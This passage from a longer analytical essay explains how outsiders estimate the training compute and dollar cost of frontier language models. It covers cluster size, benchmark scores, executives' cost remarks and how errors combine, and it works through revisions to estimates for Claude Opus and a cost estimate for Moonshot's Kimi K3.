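At the largest scales, the rule can require more text than exists. A run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 240 tokens per parameter needs 400 trillion tokens, while the unfiltered Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, had about 240 trillion before 2023. Nesov assumes that a developer has at most 200 trillion different tokens, including images and other data. If a run needs more, he splits the shortfall equally between repeating the data and enlarging the model. For example, a run of 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at about 120 tokens per parameter would ideally use 350 trillion tokens, 1.75 times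 the supply. The developer would then train a model 1.32 times the ideal size and go through the data 1.32 times, because 1.32 × 1.32 is about 1.75.

### Compute from the cluster and the length of the run

If the number of chips is known, an estimator can skip N and D and multiply chips, seconds, peak speed and utilization. Nesov assumes three months of training at 40% utilization. Rumors that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 20,000 to 25,000 A100s then give 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For later models, he starts from the size of a data center or its power supply, at about 1.5 kilowatts per H100:

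| Year of model | Assumed cluster | Power | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 32,000 H100s | 50 megawatts | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| 2025 | 100,000 H100s | 150 megawatts | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 200,000 H100s | 300 megawatts | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

These figures are for the largest run a leading company might attempt. The 300 megawatts in the last row is itself a guess, based on such a company's total computing power at the end of 2025 (one to two gigawatts). Epoch AI's least certain category is for estimates based almost entirely on plausible ranges for hardware and training time, and its example is GPT-4.

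The number format probably causes a large error in this table. From 2024 on, Nesov multiplies 40% utilization by the H100's 8-bit peak, which is twice its 16-bit peak. DeepSeek-V3 reached only 17% of its chips' 8-bit peak, and NVIDIA's best benchmark for the same model reached 21%. At V3's utilization, the 2024 cluster would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, less than half the figure in the table.

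The method also assumes that a company uses its big cluster for one big run, but a company with enough chips for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP can use them for hundreds of smaller jobs instead. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that.

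### Compute from benchmark scores

Models trained with more compute generally score higher on tests, so an estimator can work backward from the scores. Epoch AI does this when details of the hardware and the data are scarce:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that gives the score as a function of compute.
3. Take the score of the model in question and find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches it.
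4. Hold back some of the scores, repeat the fit and check that the results stay reasonable.
5. Combine the results with anything known about the developer's computing resources.

A typical S-shaped curve has a floor (the score from guessing), a ceiling, a midpoint m and a steepness k. Solved for compute, it becomes:

log₁₀ C = m + (1 ÷ k) × ln((score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − score))

Suppose a multiple-choice test has a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, and the fit gives m = 24 and k = 1.5. A score of 85% then corresponds to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 95% to 6 × 10²⁵ and 97% to 1.3 × 10²⁶. The estimate more than doubles between 95% and 97%, and a better prompt or a few mislabeled questions could easily cause that difference in score. Easy benchmarks therefore can't give reliable estimates for strong models. Averaging over many harder benchmarks makes the estimate more reliable.

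#### Why the estimates come out too high

Averaging doesn't correct for algorithmic progress. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given score with less compute, through better data, model designs and training methods. The curve is based on models that are already released and documented, which are usually older and less efficient than the model in question. It therefore shows how much compute an older recipe would have needed to reach the new model's score, which is usually more than the new model used.

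If the compute needed for a given score falls to a third every year, a curve fitted to models one year older overestimates compute by a factor of three, and one fitted to models two years older by a factor of nine. Faster progress makes these errors larger. Magic's smaller run, with a fiftieth of V4-Pro's compute, would be an extreme case, because a curve fitted to models like V4-Pro would overestimate its compute by a factor of about fifty.

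Epoch AI tries to limit the problem by fitting only to models of similar efficiency. For leading models from 2024, it used models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. This is difficult for the newest closed models, because developers rarely publish the compute of anything comparable. Past rates of progress may not be a good correction either. AP (2026) reported in November on an independent analysis that found Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

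Reinforcement learning pushes the estimates in the same direction. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Kaplan's article gives scores on Anthropic's own version of this index, along with each model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports the numbers:

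| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different texts, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company. GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text, which suggests similar pretraining, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. Its reasoning training probably took much less compute than its pretraining. On a curve fitted to older models, however, the whole gain would imply a much larger training run. The curve would also give o3 a higher compute estimate than GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5's lower loss suggests it had the larger pretraining run.

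Using loss for the estimate avoids the distortion from reinforcement learning, but a better training recipe also lowers loss without more compute, so an estimator would still need to know how efficient the recipe was.

### Compute from remarks about cost

Executives sometimes say roughly what a model cost even when they won't disclose how they trained it. In March 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", according to Mollick's note as quoted by Willison (2025). The company added that future models would be much bigger.

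An estimator can convert such a remark into training compute by dividing the cost by the price of a GPU-hour and multiplying by the number of operations a GPU performs in an hour. If "a few tens of millions" means $20–50 million, the result at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization is 1.4–3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At $3 and 30%, it is 0.7–1.8 × 10²⁵. Both ranges are well below 10²⁶, so Anthropic's two statements are consistent. The ranges also suggest that the model took no more compute than Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released eight months earlier.

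The weak point is that "cost" could mean the rental price of the chips or Anthropic's own lower cost, and it may or may not include failed attempts and post-training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had the same pretraining loss as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the two may share a base model. If they do, the figure for 3.7 might include the base model's pretraining or only the later training. Amodei had described the cost of 3.5 in almost the same words, which is consistent with a shared base model but doesn't prove it.

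The remark is still good evidence against a benchmark-based estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Anthropic's index, yet the company described the cost of both in the same terms.

### Claude Opus 4 before and after Anthropic's disclosure

Nesov's estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series combined several of these methods, starting with the size of a cluster. In December 2024, Anthropic announced that a new group of Amazon data centers would have five times the computing power used for its current generation of leading models. Nesov put the planned centers at the equivalent of 250,000 H100s, so the existing models had used the equivalent of about 50,000. It wasn't clear whether Anthropic was counting Opus 4 among those models, since it was unreleased but had probably finished pretraining.

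Three months on 50,000 H100s at 40% of their 8-bit peak comes to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To get from there to a model size, Nesov assumed 120 tokens per active parameter. When the token count is a fixed multiple r of the parameter count, D = r · N, and the usual formula becomes:

C = 6 · N · (r · N) = 6 · r · N²

Solving for N with r = 120 gives about 650 billion active parameters and 78 trillion tokens.

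Nesov then checked this size against the price of Opus. A model with 650 billion active parameters would leave Anthropic a gross margin of 83–84% over all tokens, consistent with the margin above 80% that SemiAnalysis had reported. But the reported margin is also consistent with a model with 400 billion active parameters, which would have a margin of 87–89% under the same assumptions. With the same number of tokens per active parameter, the larger model would take 2.6 times as much compute to train.

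#### What Anthropic disclosed

McCandlish's ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of the 2026 Claude models also appears in Kaplan's article from the same day, December 4. Both added that many of the models used considerably less, and that the group includes some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this information had a competitive downside but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy.

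Neither of them gave a figure for any particular model, listed the models below the limit, or published a counting method. McCandlish confirmed, in a statement that reached the forum through backslashN, that the figure includes post-training, so the number isn't low because post-training was left out. That leaves open whether Anthropic counts text that it generated and then discarded, synthetic data from other models, or the earlier training of a base model that several releases share. 机器之心 describes the limit as applying to a single training run. If Anthropic counts that way, a model built in several runs could have used more than the limit in total.

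McCandlish also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their data. If he is right, the same ceiling may not apply to models of similar ability from OpenAI or Google.

Kaplan attributes the low figures to algorithmic progress, which he considers the main source of recent gains in capability. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even with no limits on the pace of its research. Compute would still matter for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If he is right, an outsider who infers the size of a run from a model's ability or a company's budget will usually guess too high.

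#### Nesov's revision

Nesov posted new numbers the next day, in the thread that backslashN had started:

| Assumption | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Cluster, in H100 equivalents | 50,000 | 25,000 |
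| Utilization when serving users | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Pretraining compute | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The parameter count fell by less than a third, but because compute scales with its square, that change alone divides the estimate by 2.1. Halving the token ratio divides it by another two. Either change alone would have left the estimate above Anthropic's limit. With 450 billion parameters and the old ratio, the model would have taken 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and with 650 billion parameters and the new ratio, it would have taken about the same.

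The cluster calculation gives the same factor of four. Half as many chips would halve the estimated compute, and 16-bit arithmetic would halve it again at the same percentage utilization. The number format affects the estimate only by changing the chips' assumed speed. The earlier figure was probably too high even if Anthropic did use 50,000 chips and 8-bit numbers. At the 17% of peak that DeepSeek achieved, the chips would have performed about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months.

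The formula for training compute doesn't include serving utilization. Nesov had to lower the utilization assumption because a smaller model is cheaper to run, and at the old utilization Anthropic's margin would have been higher than the reported margin. Lower utilization raises the cost of each token, which brings the margin back down. On input tokens alone, lowering utilization from 60% to 40% reduces the model size that fits a given price and margin from 650 billion to about 430 billion active parameters, close to the new estimate.

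Nesov chose the revised numbers to fit the disclosure, and many other combinations would fit it just as well. The next table shows the largest model that stays below 10²⁶ FLOP in pretraining at different token ratios.

| Tokens per active parameter | Largest active parameter count |
|---|---|
| 60 | 530 billion |
| 120 | 370 billion |
| 240 | 260 billion |
| 400, as in DeepSeek-V3 | 200 billion |
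| 670, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 160 billion |

A ratio of 60 is low for a mixture-of-experts model, less than a sixth of V3's. If Anthropic trained Opus on as much data per parameter as DeepSeek typically uses, Opus would be much smaller than Nesov now thinks, and its margin would be even higher.

Post-training tightens the limit somewhat. If pretraining took 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, post-training could add at most 37% before the total reached 10²⁶. Post-training in the same proportion as DeepSeek-V3.2's, a little over 10% of pretraining cost, would fit within that 37%, but reinforcement learning that used about as much compute as pretraining would not.

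The limit may not apply to these models. Nesov guesses that it covers Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0, while the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He also suspects that Anthropic resumes pretraining on existing models instead of starting each release from scratch. The published losses are consistent with this, since Mythos Preview and Fable 5 have the same loss of 0.250 and Fable 5.1 is barely lower at 0.248. If Anthropic does resume pretraining, the token ratio rises from one release to the next, and a single estimate can't describe the whole series. Doubling the tokens for a model with 450 billion active parameters would raise its training compute to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

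Nesov cut his compute estimates for Anthropic's larger models by a factor of about four, as he did for Opus. He had put the largest 2026 model, probably Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but now uses about 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.0. He lowered his guess for the model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷. Anthropic has published no compute figure for either model.

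## How large the error is

A training cost estimate comes from multiplying and dividing several uncertain numbers, so its error is expressed as a factor. If the true token count is double the assumed one, the true cost is double the estimate, whatever the other inputs are. An error factor of 2.5 means the true value has a 90% chance of being between the estimate divided by 2.5 and the estimate multiplied by 2.5. For an estimate of $10 million, that range is $4 million to $25 million.

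### Combining the error factors

Multiplying all the error factors gives too wide a range because it assumes that every guess is wrong in the same direction, when usually some of the errors cancel. If each of four independent inputs has a 5% chance of exceeding the top of its range, the chance that all four do is about one in 160,000.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the errors in the terms of that sum are independent, their combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. The next table applies this rule to typical error factors for a partly documented model.

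| Input | Error factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Square | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (N) | 1.5 | 0.176 | 0.031 | 19% |
| Training tokens (D) | 2 | 0.301 | 0.091 | 55% |
| Utilization | 1.3 | 0.114 | 0.013 | 8% |
| Price per GPU-hour | 1.5 | 0.176 | 0.031 | 19% |

The squares add up to 0.166. The square root is 0.407, so the combined factor is 10 to the power 0.407, or about 2.5. Multiplying the four factors would have given 5.9. The combined factor for the operation count alone, which needs only N and D, is 2.2.

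Because the errors are squared when they are combined, the largest one contributes most of the total. Learning the exact utilization would barely change the combined error, while learning the exact token count would reduce it from 2.5 to 1.9. An estimator's time is therefore best spent on the least certain input, and rough values are enough for the others.

The rule is exact only if the logarithms of the inputs follow bell curves, but it is close enough for guesses of this quality. The possible values stretch further above the middle value than below it, so their average is higher than the middle value, by about 18% for an error factor of 2.5 and 80% for a factor of 6. Adding up the middle values of many estimates therefore tends to give a total that is too low.

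### Correlated inputs

Two inputs are correlated if an error in one makes a particular error in the other more likely. The rule then needs another term:

(log f)² = a² + b² + 2 × r × a × b

Here a and b are the logarithms of the two error factors, and r is the correlation between the errors. With factors of 1.5 for N and 2 for D, the error factor for compute is 2.2 if the errors are independent (r = 0). It rises to 3 if they always go in the same direction (r = 1) and falls to 1.3 if they always go in opposite directions (r = −1).

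If an estimator calculates the token count D by multiplying the parameter count N by an assumed ratio of tokens to parameters, an error in N causes an error in D in the same direction. Compute then depends on the square of N, so the error factor in N is squared. If N is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 and the ratio by a factor of 2, and the two errors are independent, compute is uncertain by a factor of about 2.9.

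A B200 does about twice as much training per hour as an H100 at typical utilization rates, so mistaking one for the other makes the GPU-hours wrong by a factor of about two. The B200 also costs more per hour, so the errors in GPU-hours and hourly price partly cancel in the cost estimate. They nearly cancelled at August 2026 rental prices, but not at late November prices.

### Errors that all estimators share

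Averaging several people's estimates reduces only the errors that differ between them. Suppose ten analysts each have an independent error factor of 3 and also share an assumption with an error factor of 2. Averaging their estimates on a logarithmic scale shrinks the independent part to 1.4 but leaves the shared part at 2. The average then has an error factor of 2.2, and adding more analysts cannot bring it below 2.

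Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a small example. Moonshot announced the model on July 16, 2026, saying that it had 2.8 trillion total parameters and used 16 of its 896 experts per token, but not how many parameters were active. DeepLearning.AI's article *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated 50 billion, which is 16/896 of the total. Nesov, commenting on the blog post *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, guessed 65 billion to allow for parameters outside the experts. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), then gave the true number as 104 billion, 1.8 times the average of the two guesses.

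Both guesses started from the experts, which hold less than half of the active parameters. The next table uses the dimensions in Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* and assumes the shared experts have the same inner width as the others.

| Part of Kimi K3 | Active parameters |
|---|---|
| 16 routed experts per layer | 48.6 billion |
| Two shared experts per layer | 12.2 billion |
| Matrices that shrink and restore the routed experts' data | 4.7 billion |
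| Routers and output projection | 1.7 billion |
| Remainder, mostly attention | 37.0 billion |
| Total | 104.2 billion |

Nesov later attributed the surprise to the size of the shared experts. They are about twice as large as Nesov had assumed, because they process a token's full list of 7,168 numbers while the routed experts process a compressed list of 3,584. But attention seems to explain more of the gap. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's attention is also larger than a standard formula predicts, so using that formula for recent Chinese models would tend to give estimates that are too low.

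Estimates for closed American models seem to have been wrong in the other direction, that is, too high. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate Claude's training compute. Consistent with this, Nesov later cut an earlier estimate to a quarter of its original value. Averaging that earlier estimate with others built on the same assumptions would not have revealed the error.

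Shared errors cancel when two models are compared. If two similar runs used the same kind of chip and an estimator uses the same wrong price for both, the ratio of their costs is still right.

### Error factors by level of disclosure

The next table gives rough error factors for pretraining estimates of a 2026 language model. The dollar column covers rental cost at contract prices. Ownership cost can differ from rental cost by more than these factors, but that difference is not an estimation error because the two are separate quantities.

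| What the developer publishes | FLOP | Dollars | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, tokens, sequence lengths, chip type and GPU-hours | 1.1 | 1.5 | Only the price is uncertain |
| Parameters and tokens | 1.2 | 1.7 | Attention is uncertain, and so are utilization and price |
| Parameters only | 2.4 | 2.7 | The token count is a guess |
| Nothing | 5 | 5.4 | Parameters and tokens are both guesses, and often linked |

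Llama 3.1 405B belongs in the first row, because the details Meta did not specify only vary its operation count from 3.8 to 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro belongs in the second row, because its range of 1.0 to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to a factor of 1.2. Most of that range comes from the unpublished mix of sequence lengths.

The dollar figure in the second row assumes an error factor of 1.3 for utilization, which may be optimistic for an unfamiliar kind of run. Erben and colleagues found that estimates from operation counts and from chip time differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If those differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about a tenth of them exceed a factor of two. Much of the difference presumably comes from guessing utilization. A factor of 1.3 is reasonable only when there are several recent runs on similar chips to compare with.

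#### When only the parameters are public

Open-weight models often fall in the third row, since anyone can count a released model's parameters but not its training tokens. Token counts for large open models in 2026 vary widely. SK Telecom used 8.2 trillion for A.X K2, while DeepSeek used 45 trillion for V4.1-Flash. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on a model from August, gives about 12.5 trillion. Someone who knew nothing else could estimate 19 trillion, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, with an error factor of 2.3.

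Guessing the number of tokens works better here than guessing the ratio of tokens to parameters. Among the 2026 models in this comparison, the highest token count is about five times the lowest, but the highest ratio is eleven times the lowest. Developers seem to train small and large models on fairly similar amounts of text.

Token counts from different developers are not strictly comparable. Motif's tokenizer can combine several words into a single token, so 12.5 trillion of its tokens hold more text than 12.5 trillion ordinary ones. The compute formula uses the number of tokens, not the amount of text, so this difference matters only when someone estimates one model's token count from another's.

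#### When nothing is public

For closed models, even the size is uncertain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates total parameters by asking models about increasingly obscure facts, on the theory that a larger model can store more of them. It compares the score with those of open models whose size is known. Four versions of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2, all with 1.0 trillion parameters, show how precise this is:

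| Model | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 682 billion |
| Kimi K2.6, with reasoning | 909 billion |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 1.1 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 1.4 trillion |

The highest estimate is twice the lowest, although the models are the same size. K2.5 was trained on about twice as much data as K2 and could reason before answering. Both differences probably helped it recall more facts.

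Another problem is that the method estimates total parameters, while training compute depends on active parameters. According to a critique titled *Or, did a chief scientist of an AI assistant startup conclusively show ...*, total parameters predict factual knowledge considerably better than active parameters do. The paper puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 5.3 trillion total parameters. If the model uses between an eighth and a 35th of them per token, it has between 150 and 660 billion active parameters, so the conversion alone introduces an error factor of 2.1. Estimates based on the price of input tokens have about the same spread.

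If the errors in N and D were independent, a factor of 2.1 for N and 3 for D would give a factor of 3.8 for compute. If they always went in the same direction, the factor would be 6.3. The table's 5 is a compromise between the two. The factor for dollars is only slightly higher, because uncertainty in the price of a GPU-hour adds little to an error this large.

### Epoch AI's bands and the Commission's margin

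Epoch AI attaches one of three confidence labels to the models in its database. Each one stands for a 90% interval:

| Label | Error factor | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer reports the figures, or utilization is the only assumption |
| Likely | 10 | The developer leaves out something more important |
| Speculative | 31 | The estimate rests mostly on plausible ranges for hardware and time |

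MedBERT, a medical language model, is an example of the middle label. Its developers trained it on one V100 for a week but did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's fast matrix units. Those details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

The first three rows of the disclosure table all fall within "Confident", and the last falls within "Likely". Epoch AI's bands look much wider partly because they are categories, so a model with fully published figures gets the same label as one with an error factor of 2.5. The label also reflects the most uncertain of compute, parameters and dataset size, so a model can have a wide band because its dataset size is unknown, even if its compute is fairly well established.

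Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as an example of its widest error band, a factor of 31 in either direction. This gives a range of 7 × 10²³ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP around the earlier figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵. If the rumored size of GPT-4's cluster is right, a three-month run could not have reached the top of that range, because the chips would have produced only about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed. The band therefore makes sense mainly as an allowance for the rumors being wrong.

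The European Commission asks for far more precision. Its 30% margin allows the true value to be 0.7 to 1.3 times the developer's estimate, an error factor of 1.3 upward and 1.4 downward. The Commission attaches no probability to the margin and relies on the developer's "best judgement", though it expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

Developers can meet this standard because they know how many chips they used and for how long, and their software logs the speed of every training step. Outsiders can meet it for pretraining, but only if they know the number of parameters and tokens. The Commission allows an error of up to 30% because developers sometimes have to estimate compute before training ends.

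A developer who guesses utilization could still exceed the Commission's margin of error. The Commission's worked examples assume 50% utilization. If a mixture-of-experts run reached only 35%, its true compute would be 70% of an estimate that assumed 50%, right at the limit the Commission allows. At 28% utilization, it would be 56%, which is outside the margin.

### Kimi K3 from parameters to dollars

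Kimi K3 belongs in the third row of the disclosure table. The error in its active parameter count is small enough to ignore. Rots's *Kimi K3* (2026), an independent implementation of the published design, has 104.1 billion active parameters, within 0.1% of Moonshot's 104.2 billion. But NVIDIA (2026), which hosts the model, lists the size of the training data as "Undisclosed", and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company's announcement, gives no token count, GPU-hours or cost.

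#### Tokens

The best evidence for K3's token count is how much data Moonshot used for its earlier models. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes continuing from K2 with about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, for a total of roughly 30 trillion. K3 has a different kind of attention and differently shaped experts, so Moonshot almost certainly trained it from scratch. Since Moonshot already had roughly 30 trillion tokens of training data, it is unlikely to have used much less for a model three times as large.

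DeepSeek's two V4 models, released the same year, were trained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. A central guess of 32 trillion fits both comparisons and is about 307 tokens per active parameter.

An error factor of 2 gives a range of 16 to 64 trillion tokens. The low end is about what K2 used. The high end would be 614 tokens per active parameter, a little below V4-Pro's 670. A rule of 120 tokens per active parameter would give 12.5 trillion. That is possible, but it would mean Moonshot used less data than it had for a model from the year before.

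#### Operations

With the central guess, pretraining took:

6 × (104.2 × 10⁹) × (32 × 10¹²) = 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The estimate ranges from 1.0 to 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using DeepLearning.AI's early guess of 50 billion active parameters would have given 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU AI Act's threshold instead of twice the threshold.

Moonshot says K3's design and training recipe make it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. That shouldn't lower the estimate, because the company means that K3 learns more from the same compute. Each token still takes six operations per active parameter.

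Two corrections would raise the estimate slightly, but both are small beside a factor of two in the token count. The first is for an extra attention step that lets each K3 layer draw on the outputs of earlier layers. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, this adds about 4% to training cost. The second is for ordinary attention. Of K3's 93 layers, 69 use a form of attention whose compute per token doesn't grow with sequence length, and the other 24 compare each token with all the earlier ones. If the attention heads are 128 numbers wide, a common size, those 24 layers add about 2% at 8,000 tokens and 19% at 64,000. Rots's implementation increases the sequence length from 8,000 tokens to a million over a schedule, but it's unclear how many tokens Moonshot used at each length.

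Post-training could matter more. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes nine teacher models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, which Moonshot distilled into the final model. Moonshot also created 51.2 million sandboxes for training and evaluation, which are isolated virtual computers where the model runs tasks. These details are not enough to calculate the number of post-training tokens. Using the earlier range of 10–100% of pretraining compute for post-training raises the total to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 1.4 to 6.3 × 10²⁵.

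#### GPU-hours

Moonshot has not said which chips it used for pretraining. Tom's Hardware (2026), in an article on K3's release, concludes from the company's disclosures that it has export-grade Nvidia chips and others from a second, unnamed vendor. The simplest approach is to count in H800-hours, as if all the work had run on that chip. At 28% utilization, the middle value for mixture-of-experts models on this generation of chips, pretraining takes:

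2.0 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.28) = 20 million H800-hours

Combining an error factor of 1.3 for utilization with the factor of 2 for tokens gives a total error factor of 2.1, or a range of 10 to 42 million GPU-hours. Ten thousand H800s would need about 84 days for the central estimate, a normal length for a large run.

The real number of chip-hours could be far outside this range if Moonshot used other hardware. Its announcement mentions tests on the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China with about 15% of the H800's peak speed. If the run had used only H20s at the same utilization, it would have taken 134 million chip-hours. The cost would rise much less, because an H20-hour should be much cheaper than an H800-hour.

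#### Dollars

For a model released in July, $2 per hour is a fair middle value among the one-year H100 contracts of early 2026, and an error factor of 1.5 gives a range of $1.33 to $3.00. At $2 per hour, pretraining cost about $40 million.

The three error factors of 2, 1.3 and 1.5 combine to 2.3, so the 90% interval is $17 million to $93 million. The true figure has about an even chance of lying between $28 million and $57 million. If the doubt about Moonshot's chips justifies a factor of 2 for price instead of 1.5, the 90% interval widens to between $15 million and $111 million.

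This figure is the rental value of the final pretraining run and excludes post-training, experiments and staff. On the same assumptions about chips and price, V4-Pro's pretraining comes to $19.5 million, about half as much. The ratio is more reliable than either dollar figure because errors in price and utilization largely cancel. Most of the remaining error comes from K3's token count.

### The disclosure that would help most

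The token count accounts for 67% of the squared error in K3's cost, price for 23% and utilization for 10%. The next table shows how the error factors for pretraining would change if Moonshot published one more fact.

| New disclosure | Error factor for FLOP | Error factor for dollars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Utilization | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Price paid per GPU-hour | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Training tokens | 1.1 | 1.6 |
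| Chip type and GPU-hours | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The number of training tokens is the most useful figure for estimating the operation count. Knowing it would leave only the small corrections for attention, and the estimate would be precise enough to meet the Commission's standard.

GPU-hours would be slightly better for estimating the cost, provided that Moonshot also named the chip, because an estimator could multiply them by a price per GPU-hour without knowing the number of tokens or the utilization. GPU-hours would also give a fairly good operation count, since the estimator would have to guess only the utilization.

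Moonshot has already narrowed the range by publishing K3's active parameter count. Before that, the count would also have needed an error factor of about 2, making the error factor for dollars 3.0 instead of 2.3. The central estimate improved by more than that. With Nesov's figure of 65 billion active parameters, K3's pretraining would have appeared to cost $25 million instead of $40 million.
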